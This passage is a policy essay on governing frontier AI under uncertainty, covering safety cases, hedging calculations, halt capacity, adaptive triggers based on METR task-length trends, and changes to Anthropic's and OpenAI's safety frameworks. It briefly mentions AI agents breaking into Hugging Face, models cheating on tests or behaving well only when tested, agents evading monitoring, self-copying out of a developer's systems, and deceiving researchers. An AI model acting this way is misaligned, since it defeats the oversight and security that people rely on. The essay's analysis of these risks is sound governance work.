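Good evidence is of little use to an official who doesn't understand it. Developers increasingly present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because people have less time to examine such documents and AI can write coherent ones.

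One proposal is for decision-makers to show that they understand four things: the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making. For instance, someone asked to approve a coding agent for a factory should be able to explain why the options are approval and refusal and don't include a limited trial.

The proposal requires two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, justifies the claim that the available understanding is good enough. It covers whether the argument holds together, rests on evidence and agrees with outside sources, and whether its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. The decision-maker uses the second, the Personal Understanding Statement, to show that she can explain the case, follow its reasoning, challenge it, say how it might need revising and predict what would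 happen if conditions changed. An examiner could test her by asking her to defend the case without AI assistance, or by giving her a plausible but flawed AI-written argument.

She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item. She may rely on a specialist for some items if she explains why that trust is justified. If the decision depends on a gap that she can neither close nor safely leave to a specialist, she should not decide yet. Similarly, evidence that would close a gap is worth buying only if it could change her decision.

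Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They found that it changed the system and the decision under review, but they have not tried their tests on real decision-makers. At OpenAI, such a register might have prompted leaders to ask in July what they didn't know about the agents' communication. It could not have shown them what the other team had seen, and a hurried company could fill it in carelessly.

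### How paying for evidence goes wrong

A test stops being informative when every strong model reaches its ceiling. If a slightly dangerous model and an extremely dangerous one both get full marks, the score can't help anyone choose between Prepare and License. The ceiling can also be well below 100%. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face incident, and some may have been impossible. If all 198 were, the highest score possible without cheating would be 78%, and a model that reached it would still seem to have room for improvement. Test designers need to replace tasks that every strong model can solve and check that the hardest tasks have solutions.

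Developers also control much of the evidence. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates the team could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. The team's remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, although the two sides' dispute depends largely on how well they work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where the report notes it.

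Voluntary access still produced over a thousand unedited transcripts, but the next company can refuse. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the think tank LawAI, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, according to Common Dreams. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. A bill from November 2026 would create an investigations board for cyber and AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no enforcement powers and would not assign liability. That might make companies more candid, but somebody else would have to act on the board's findings.

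Finally, a government can use research as an excuse for delay. Suppose the third official leaves AI without safeguards during a perfect study, and a share x of all losses occurs in that time. Her expected loss is 36x + 11(1 − x), which is lower than the 17.80 from licensing without a study only if x is below about 27%. With the imperfect test, x must be below about 8%. Licensing AI during the study is better than either of these, with an expected loss of 17.80x + 11(1 − x) if the study is perfect. The main exception is a rule that would stop people from learning, as when harms become visible only through use. An official who proposes more research should therefore have to say when it will end and which safeguards will apply until then.

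## Hedging by preparing to act later

Besides imposing a strict rule now or waiting for evidence, a government can spend money now so that it can act quickly and competently later. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement for *Radical Optionality*, a talk at Harvard, sums up the usual advice on AI as either "we don't know enough; do nothing" or "we know enough; regulate today".

Spending on preparation is a hedge because it limits the loss if the risk proves large, at some cost if the risk proves small. A homeowner whose house never burns down gets nothing back for her insurance premiums, but that doesn't make the insurance a mistake. Whistleblower protection, by contrast, is a no-regret measure because its benefits can exceed its cost even if AI never threatens a catastrophe. A standby team of AI emergency inspectors would have little to do in that case, and the government would have lost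 the money it spent on their salaries. A minister who promises that such a team will cost nothing will struggle to defend its budget after five years without an emergency.

### A third choice in the example

In the two-period example, a strict rule now has an expected loss of 8 + 20p, and waiting has one of 53.92p, where p is the chance that the technology is dangerous. Suppose the government instead spends 1 unit on evaluations and on powers it can use at short notice. The chance of discovering a real danger rises from 80% to 95%, and the chance that the harm comes first falls from 20% to 10%. If the technology is dangerous, the expected loss, apart from the 1 unit already spent, is:

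0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 28 + 0.05 × 100) = 38.44

The hedge therefore has an expected loss of 1 + 38.44p.

| Chance of danger | Wait | Hedge | Strict rule now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.08 | 1.77 | 8.40 | Wait |
| 10% | 5.39 | 4.84 | 10.00 | Hedge |
| 20% | 10.78 | 8.69 | 12.00 | Hedge |
| 30% | 16.18 | 12.53 | 14.00 | Hedge |
| 50% | 26.96 | 20.22 | 18.00 | Strict rule now |

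The hedge is the best of the three options for forecast probabilities from about 6.5% to 38%. An official who puts the probability at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 30% can therefore both choose the hedge without changing their forecasts. If it weren't available, the first would wait and the second would impose the rule.

That agreement depends on the premium. If the hedge cost 3 units instead of 1, it would be the best choice only between about 19% and 27%. Above roughly 3.65 units, it would never be the best choice.

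### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a whole programme of preparation. Both work at LawAI, and they start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. It is deeply uncertain what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how best to govern them.
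3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

The argument for starting now depends mainly on the fourth assumption. If a government could recruit experts, set up secure channels for company secrets and write good rules within a month, it could safely wait until the danger was clear.

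Several of the recommended measures are familiar ones: reports to regulators, published safety policies, audits, whistleblower protection and better security for model weights. Winter and Bullock would add a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to have more funding and a legal mandate. They also want secure ways for agencies and allied governments to share what they learn. They oppose sweeping federal bans on state AI laws, such as the ten-year moratorium that the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop in 2025. Congress passes so few laws that such a ban would probably remain in place for years with nothing to replace the state laws.

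They concede that most of these policies would be redundant if AI progress stalled. The programme as a whole is therefore a hedge, although parts of it would be useful anyway.

### Is readiness worth almost any price?

Winter and Bullock see almost no limit to the money, effort or political capital a government should use to keep its options open. They say that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify it a thousand times over.

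That conclusion doesn't follow unless the effect is large. Suppose a $1 billion measure has a 5% chance of working, and success would lower the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Success would then avert $20 billion of expected loss. The measure is worth 5% of that, or $1 billion, so it only breaks even. If success lowered the chance of disaster by only 0.01 points, the measure would be worth a tenth of its cost.

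The two-period example also shows that the value of readiness is limited. An official who is worried enough can impose the strict rule today at a cost of 8, so being ready to impose it later can't save her more than 8. On the original numbers, she should never pay more than about 3.65 for readiness. If all the harms were ten times as large, that maximum would rise only to about 4.65, because she would then impose the rule today at much lower probabilities of danger.

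The ceiling disappears if the strict rule isn't available, for instance because the legislature would vote it down. The official can then only wait or prepare, and preparation becomes more valuable in proportion to the harm. Winter and Bullock believe that measures like a treaty against frontier development have no realistic chance in the near future in America or Europe. Their advice to spend freely makes most sense for a government in that position. (The example also leaves out one benefit of preparation, which is that trained inspectors would make a strict rule work better too.)

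Current budgets are small. According to Bullock (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and an official could support raising the American budget to the same level without believing that money is no object. Political capital is harder to increase. A minister who uses up her colleagues' goodwill on reforming civil service pay may have none left when she needs their votes for a licensing law.

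The essay also says its measures would have almost no effect on innovation. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which announced the essay, accepts that some safety measures do hinder innovation and makes the claim only for a particular class of policies. The claim is most convincing for reporting requirements. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea.

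The claim is weaker for flexible definitions. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock want agencies to write such definitions because an agency could have updated the threshold much faster than a legislature. But they also think legislators probably added the $100 million figure to reassure startups, and a startup can't rely on a threshold that an agency might lower next year. Some investors may stay away for that reason, even if the agency never changes the threshold.

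### Objections from both sides

People who want strict rules now can accept all four assumptions and still reject the programme. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call light-touch governance "extremely unsafe". They expect companies to race one another, foreign governments to steal advanced models, and developers to release highly capable models openly. All of this could happen before a government has finished recruiting its experts.

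Winter and Bullock answer that governments are bad at predicting technology and find it hard to change course. For example, in 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Winter and Bullock also argue that restrictions in democracies wouldn't stop research in authoritarian states, and that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Finally, they rely on a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. But that history, like the optimists' record of averted dooms, could not include a fatal mistake, because nobody would have survived to record it.

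Their last, political argument is that even people who want much stricter rules should support preparation while they continue to campaign. For an official who puts the danger at 50%, the strict rule has an expected loss of 18, the hedge 20.22 and waiting 26.96. If she can support the hedge without weakening her campaign for the strict rule, she should. If she has to choose between a certain hedge and a campaign that would leave nothing in place if it failed, she should hold out for the strict rule only if its chance of passing is above about 75%.

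Libertarians object that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But they reply that no sensible person would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons unregulated, and that AI may turn out to have comparable military uses. If it does, an unprepared government might regulate in a panic, which would be worse for companies too.

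Bullock concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers. In the example, at a 10% chance of danger, the hedge is better than waiting by 0.55 units, while wrongly imposing the strict rule on a safe technology loses 8 units. The hedge would therefore lose its advantage if having the powers ready gave the government a one-in-thirteen chance of making that mistake. Someone who thinks the chance is higher than that should oppose ready powers, but could still accept more evaluations.

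### Building the capacity to halt

A much stronger hedge would be the capacity to stop frontier development altogether. Barnett and Scher call this an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments decide to. They want an eventual halt, possibly lasting decades, but recognise that there isn't enough political support for one now, so they mainly ask governments to preserve the option.

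Computer chips are the most obvious means of control because training advanced AI takes many specialised chips, which are easy to count, hard to hide in large numbers and available from only a few suppliers. Governments could record where the chips are and develop ways to check what people use them for. They would also need to decide who could order a halt, which activities it would cover and how they would respond to a violation. The first version of such a system might operate only in the United States, since an American halt could leave time to negotiate with China if American companies were far enough ahead.

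Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's computers. They would then impose a pause of months or years while they built something more durable. Finally, they would impose a moratorium that could last decades. A government might need only the first stage, so the preparations could also appeal to people who expect terrorists to misuse AI but doubt that AI will escape human control.

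False alarms could make the capacity to halt worthless. In the two-future loss table, Prepare has an expected loss of 2 + 68q and License 12 + 33q, where q is the chance of the irreversible future. Suppose that adding the capacity to halt adds 3 to Prepare's loss in both futures and gives the government an even chance of stopping in time in the irreversible future, which would cut the original loss of 70 to 35. The new strategy has an expected loss of 5 + 50.5q and is the best choice when q is between about 17% and 40%. But if the government also had a 10% chance of halting by mistake in the mild future, it would never be the best choice. This calculation assumes that a mistaken halt lasts as long and does as much damage as a justified one. A system with several levels of response would reduce the damage, because officials could begin with a short pause and investigate.

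This option can also expire. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous work, other countries may learn to make their own chips, and developers may release model weights that nobody can recall. Barnett and Scher say researchers still need to determine how much proliferation would make a halt infeasible. A government that waits for public support before starting may therefore wait too long.

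The power to stop AI everywhere would tempt an authoritarian government. Barnett and Scher argue that a treaty with the same obligations for every member would be safer than a halt imposed by one dominant country. They still rate the plan's risk of locking in bad values or institutions as moderate, and its other three main risks (loss of control, misuse and war) as low. They cite the treaties on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as partial precedents, but concede that countries gave up less by signing those, and that it is harder to tell dangerous computing from harmless computing.

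### Planning for the day prevention fails

Emergency plans are needed even when prevention is good. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts to cause serious harm, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on testing models and deciding whether to release them. The policies include little about how companies, cloud providers, utilities and governments would work together after a failure, so these organisations might first discuss it during a crisis.

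The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself. Each organisation would file a plan in advance, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would organise exercises and compare the plans, which could reveal conflicts before an incident. For instance, a developer might rely on a cloud company to suspend an agent's accounts within an hour, while the cloud company planned to wait two days for a court order.

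The registry is useful under deep uncertainty because organisations can tell one another how they would respond to a disaster without agreeing on how likely it is. Mengesha thinks this openness could achieve a good deal even without legally binding promises. Incentives are a harder problem, because a company that keeps an emergency team pays for it alone while everyone benefits, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others. The paper suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and making organisations forfeit a bond if they fail to act as promised.

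OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in. Agreed procedures for tracing an attack by unknown agents might have shortened that time, but they would have helped less with the warning that didn't get from one OpenAI team to another.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, makes a commercial and strategic case for resilience. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, so a country's success will depend on how much benefit remains after the damage is subtracted. He sets aside extinction and extreme abundance and describes four futures in between, from occasional small incidents to destruction that far outweighs the benefits.

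In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the country that got there first. How long this takes depends on how much accidents cost. In an invented example, AI brings benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 98, so the leader gains 2 a year. The follower's accidents cost 93.1, so it gains 6.9 a year and, even if it starts five years late, catches up about seven years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, catching up would take 405 years. Resilience is therefore a way to win the race only if AI turns out to be very accident-prone, and is otherwise ordinary insurance.

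Jackson's most distinctive advice is to keep ways of working that don't depend on AI. A power company could preserve manual controls and staff who know how to use them, and an emergency service could keep a separate radio system. These fallbacks cost money every year, even if nobody ever needs them.

He also warns that legal authority is of little use without a practical way to exercise it. A city might have the right to cut off an AI agent that was disrupting the power grid, but many customers share a data centre, and it can be very hard to tell whose system is responsible. Unless the operator had prepared, officials might have to shut down the whole building, including services that a hospital needed. Data centres should therefore develop ways to isolate one customer's system.

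### How hedges fail

Powers can lapse before anyone needs them. The reporting rule proposed under Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents authority over industry for national defence. Some conservatives objected to using the Act this way. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A law passed by Congress would have been harder to undo, though it would also have been more difficult to obtain.

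Governments can also misuse powers meant for emergencies. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, America's defence ministry, in which the government appeared to be using authorities meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for its position in contract negotiations. But the same steps, such as forcing a developer to change a model, might be necessary in a real emergency. Partly because of the risk of abuse, Winter and Bullock don't recommend a radical expansion of emergency powers. Without one, however, even a well-informed government could be unable to stop a developer in time. One compromise would be an emergency order that expires after a few weeks unless the legislature renews it.

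Capacity that nobody uses tends to decay. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, live monitoring turns into occasional check-ins, and that organisations may file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out. If neglect halved both improvements in the two-period example, the hedge would be the best choice only between about 13% and 26%. Unannounced drills test this capacity better than paperwork does. For example, a regulator could ask a data centre to isolate one customer's agents within an hour and check whether it did.

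Preparation can become a substitute for action, just as a modest reporting law can. In the two-period example, an official who puts the danger above about 43% should impose the strict rule now, even if the hedge is free. Below that, the hedge works only if the government acts when the alarm comes. The figures so far assume that it always does. If officials ignored half of all alarms, whether or not they had prepared, the hedge would be the best choice only for an official who puts the danger between about 13% and 14%. Below that range, preparing would not be worth the money, and above it the strict rule would be better because it would already be in force. Bullock acknowledges that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. A government that waits for the alarm before settling that question could easily lose the time it hoped to save by preparing.

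## Setting triggers for stronger measures

The hedge in the two-period example works only if the government acts when the alarm comes, so officials have to decide beforehand what will count as an alarm. A trigger is an observable event or measurement that brings a prepared safeguard into force. If officials set it too high, the danger arrives before the safeguard takes effect. If they set it too low, society pays for protection it doesn't need yet, and people may stop taking alarms seriously.

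### How London plans for a rising sea

The engineers who protect London from the sea have a similar problem. After the floods of 1953, it took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river, and the defences that go with it. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century, but planners who wait to find out could run out of time to build new defences.

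In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The plan uses adaptive pathways, which are sequences of measures with agreed conditions for moving from one to the next. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, describe the method as it stood while the plan was being prepared.

Planners begin by mapping the possible sequences of measures. If the highest tides keep rising, London can raise its walls, then improve the existing barrier or set aside land to hold floodwater, and later build a new barrier. The planners don't need to know when each step will be necessary, only what conditions would make the current measure inadequate. For example, the barrier needs maintenance between closures, so the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years,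 gives a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Once the sea is high enough to force more closures than that, London needs taller walls upstream so that the gates can stay open on more high tides.

Next, the planners choose signals. The agency tracks ten, including sea level, the condition of the walls and the number of people living behind them. Finally, the planners estimate when a signal will reach its limit and subtract the lead time, which is the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it work. The result is the latest date for a decision.

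Suppose the present walls will be too low once the sea has risen another 10 cm, and raising them takes 15 years. The sea rose 3.6 mm a year on average between 1990 and 2018. At that rate it will take about 28 years to rise 10 cm, so the decision can wait 13 years. If the rate increases to 5 mm a year, the decision can wait only five years. Since any forecast has a margin of error, Ramsbottom and Reeder recommend deciding at the early end of the range instead of at the best estimate.

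According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the plan's first full review brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040. The agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15. It had favoured two of the options for the barrier, but it reopened all the options when a new study found that their costs and benefits were closer than the agency had thought.

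This is good evidence that an agency can revise its own deadlines, but it doesn't yet show that the pathway works, because London won't choose its next barrier for years. The review was also late. In 2021 the agency promised an updated plan for 2022, but it didn't publish one until April 2023.

### Drawing a pathway for AI

A government could draw the same kind of pathway for AI. Here is an invented one:

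| Measure in force | When it stops being enough | Early signal | Next measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers test their own models | Developers miss dangerous abilities | Outsiders get higher scores from the same models | Compulsory outside tests |
| Compulsory outside tests | Models behave well only in tests | Models' written reasoning mentions being tested | Licences, with monitoring of real use |
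| Licences with monitoring | Agents can get past the monitoring | Hired attackers defeat it in drills | A halt on more capable models |

Planning the whole sequence in advance shows which early decisions would rule out later steps. Nobody can monitor how people use a model after its developer has published the weights, so this government has to decide its policy on publication before it reaches the licensing stage. Similarly, the Thames planners ask local authorities to keep sites free for defences that London may never build, because it would be hard to build a wall on land already occupied by a housing estate.

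The comparison with the Thames has limits. A developer that tests its own model may lose sales if the result is alarming, while nobody makes money from a low reading on a tide gauge. Sea level also changes more slowly than AI. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes reviews every five years and a new plan every ten, but an AI plan on that schedule would be obsolete long before its first review.

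### How early the trigger has to be

At 3.6 mm a year, a 15-year lead time puts the Thames trigger about 5 cm below the danger level. AI needs a much wider margin because some of its abilities have been growing exponentially. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

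trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose officials think a certain danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work, and the safeguard takes 24 months to build. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 4 months, it will double six times while they build, so the trigger must be set at 2.5 hours, 1/64 of the danger level. If it doubles every 7 months, the trigger can be set at roughly 15 hours, about 1/11 of the danger level.

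Both doubling times come from published estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

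| Estimate | Doubling time | Trigger below the danger level by | Trigger if the danger begins at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times | 32 minutes |
| Anthropic | about 4 months | 64 times | 2.5 hours |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | about 48 times | 3.4 hours |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | about 11 times | 15 hours |

Under the four-month estimate, this trigger has already been met. METR's January table put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, or nearly 3.6 hours, and OpenAI released that model in August 2025. A government with a 24-month lead time should have started building by then.

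These estimates have serious limits. They depend on the starting year the analyst chooses, and a trend in software tasks may not hold for biology or persuasion. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could now confirm that a model had reached 160 hours.

Errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the measurements. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent results by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size moves the estimated date of danger by less than six weeks. But if officials assume a doubling time of seven months and set the trigger at 15 hours when the true figure is four months, the danger arrives less than 14 months after the trigger, and society is unprotected for about ten months. If they assume four months and the true figure is seven, the safeguard is ready 18 months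 early. Ramsbottom and Reeder's advice to use the early end of the range makes sense if ten months without protection would be worse than paying for 18 months of unneeded protection.

Officials can also underestimate the lead time, as the Thames planners did. If tests take place every six months and officials need two more months to agree on what a result means, the lead time grows from 24 months to 32, and the trigger has to be set at 1/256 of the danger level. If building took 48 months instead of 24, the trigger would have to be 1/4,096 of the danger level, even without those delays. That is a task of about two minutes, shorter than tasks GPT-4 could do in March 2023, according to METR's figures.

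Shortening the lead time is therefore usually better than refining the forecast. With a four-month doubling time, officials can set the trigger twice as high for every four months they cut from the lead time. A government that had already hired inspectors and drafted rules might need only 8 months, and could wait until models reached 40 hours.

An early trigger is also hard to defend in public, because AI will still look harmless when the trigger goes off. Mengesha warns that false alarms reduce trust in a warning system and create pressure to relax its standards. People are bad at imagining exponential growth, too. Winter and Bullock cite the International Energy Agency, which predicted for more than a decade that growth in solar power would level off, while solar power kept growing at roughly 25% a year.

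One solution is to give a safeguard two triggers. Suppose hiring and drafting, which are cheap, take the first 18 of the 24 months, and bringing a costly rule into force takes the last six. The government could start preparing at 2.5 hours and wait until about 57 hours, six months before the danger, to decide whether to impose the rule. METR's present tasks can't provide a test that works at 57 hours, so the preparations should include developing one.

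### What a complete commitment contains

An if-then commitment is a promise to adopt a stated safeguard if a stated trigger occurs. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the basic form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place. The developer also promises to delay deployment if the safeguard isn't ready, which makes the commitment more demanding.

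Such a promise suits people who disagree about the future. A sceptic who thinks AI will never be able to break into well-defended networks loses little by agreeing to strict rules for models that can. A worried colleague gets a rule that applies as soon as the danger appears, without having to win the argument first. But they have to agree on more than X and Y. A complete commitment has six parts:

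| Part | An invented example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model breaks into 3 of 10 well-defended test networks without help | People argue about what "dangerous" means |
| Test | A government institute runs the attacks within 30 days of the end of training | The developer chooses an easy test |
| Safeguard | Only vetted security staff may use the model, and the developer logs every session | The developer calls its existing practice sufficient |
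| Deadline | Before anyone outside the test team uses the model | Protection arrives months after release |
| Judge | Three outside experts decide, and an unclear result counts as crossing the line | The developer decides in its own favour |
| Consequence of breach | The developer forfeits a $1 billion bond | Breaking the promise is the profitable choice |

The bond has to be large enough to deter cheating. If a developer could earn $400 million by releasing a model early and had a 50% chance of being caught, it would expect to profit from cheating with any bond below $800 million.

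A definite trigger also helps people cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute money to avoid a disaster. When players didn't know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI developers who can't tell what their rivals will treat as too dangerous have a similar reason not to cooperate.

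### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It linked sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what models could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need stricter protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research group GovAI, the promise also covered deployment.

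The system worked as planned for one level. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including software that screens requests and answers for content on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy gave staff a reason to build these defences faster, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explains that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models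 were available by the time such studies ended. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the newest models at the end of a one-year trial can complete tasks eight times as long as the tested model can.

Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the American government had moved towards promoting growth and competition instead. Anthropic doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone, citing a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

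Competition was another reason. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

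The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. They asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't keep it.

The critics are right that the change reduced the value of such promises. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the part of its promise that it expected to hurt while keeping the part it could manage. Ambiguous evidence is also a weak reason for dropping the promise, because a company can specify in advance how it will treat an unclear result. Anthropic had already been following such a rule in practice, adopting the safeguards whenever it was unsure.

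The argument about rivals is stronger. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the risk may go up. But that depends on how far behind the rival is. A developer with a nine-month lead can pause for six months and still be ahead, so Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever its lead was long enough. The old policy was already somewhat flexible in this way. Mengesha notes that it allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy openly. It says it rejected the option of defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply.

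Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals in place of the old promise, and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. These changes give outsiders more information than before but less assurance about what Anthropic will do if the risk becomes serious. The policy's text also changes often. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and the end of May 2026.

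### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ties safeguards to capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the framework's first version to December 2023. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply the framework's Critical cybersecurity level for the first time. A model reaches this level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

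On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in had made stronger monitoring and containment during training more urgent. By then OpenAI had also paused some training. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold.

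Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and says the company has significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may wrongly flag ordinary users' legitimate work as an attack and slow or stop it, even if the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

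The commitment did lead OpenAI to act when it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, and to tell the public within a day. But reaching the Critical level led only to more safeguards, restricted access, and a delay of weeks at most. The release came 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning. Someone who took "Critical" to mean that a model was too dangerous to release will find this alarming, while someone who thinks the safeguards are good enough will say that the framework worked. OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it, and judged the safeguards sufficient.

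OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level. A threshold based only on a model's capabilities may miss a less capable model that misbehaves in a badly secured test.

### How triggers grow old

Thresholds are also harder to change in laws than in company policies. If SB 1047 had become law, its $100 million training-cost threshold would have looked outdated within months, when DeepSeek reported training a model for under $6 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff and equipment.

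A cost threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models for less. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year. Four years after a law sets a threshold of $100 million, a developer could spend just under that amount on a model that would have cost $1.6 billion at the start, and the law wouldn't apply. The threshold can also become too low. If companies in general spend more on AI, many harmless specialised models will cost more than $100 million and have to follow rules written for dangerous ones.

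Thresholds based on behaviour can become outdated too, because people get used to what once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a 2020 commitment that developers would pause if AI showed signs of deceiving people or pretending to share their goals. AI models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should pause now, as people would have promised to do in 2020.

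That conclusion is too quick, because someone writing in 2020 knew much less about what such behaviour would look like. A model that deceives a researcher in a contrived experiment may be less dangerous than the writer had in mind. But the post is right that it is tempting to decide a trigger was badly chosen only after it has gone off. One defence is to write down beforehand what evidence would justify changing the trigger and require a published reason for every change.

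### Keeping triggers useful

Such thresholds would go out of date more slowly if an agency could update them, as Winter and Bullock recommend, but an agency under political pressure could raise a threshold as easily as lower it. The Thames plan suggests a way to limit that discretion. When the Environment Agency reviews the plan, it may change the deadline for raising each wall, but it doesn't propose to change the new heights. An AI law could similarly specify the harm it is meant to prevent, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital network, and let the agency revise only the measurements used to detect models capable of causing it.

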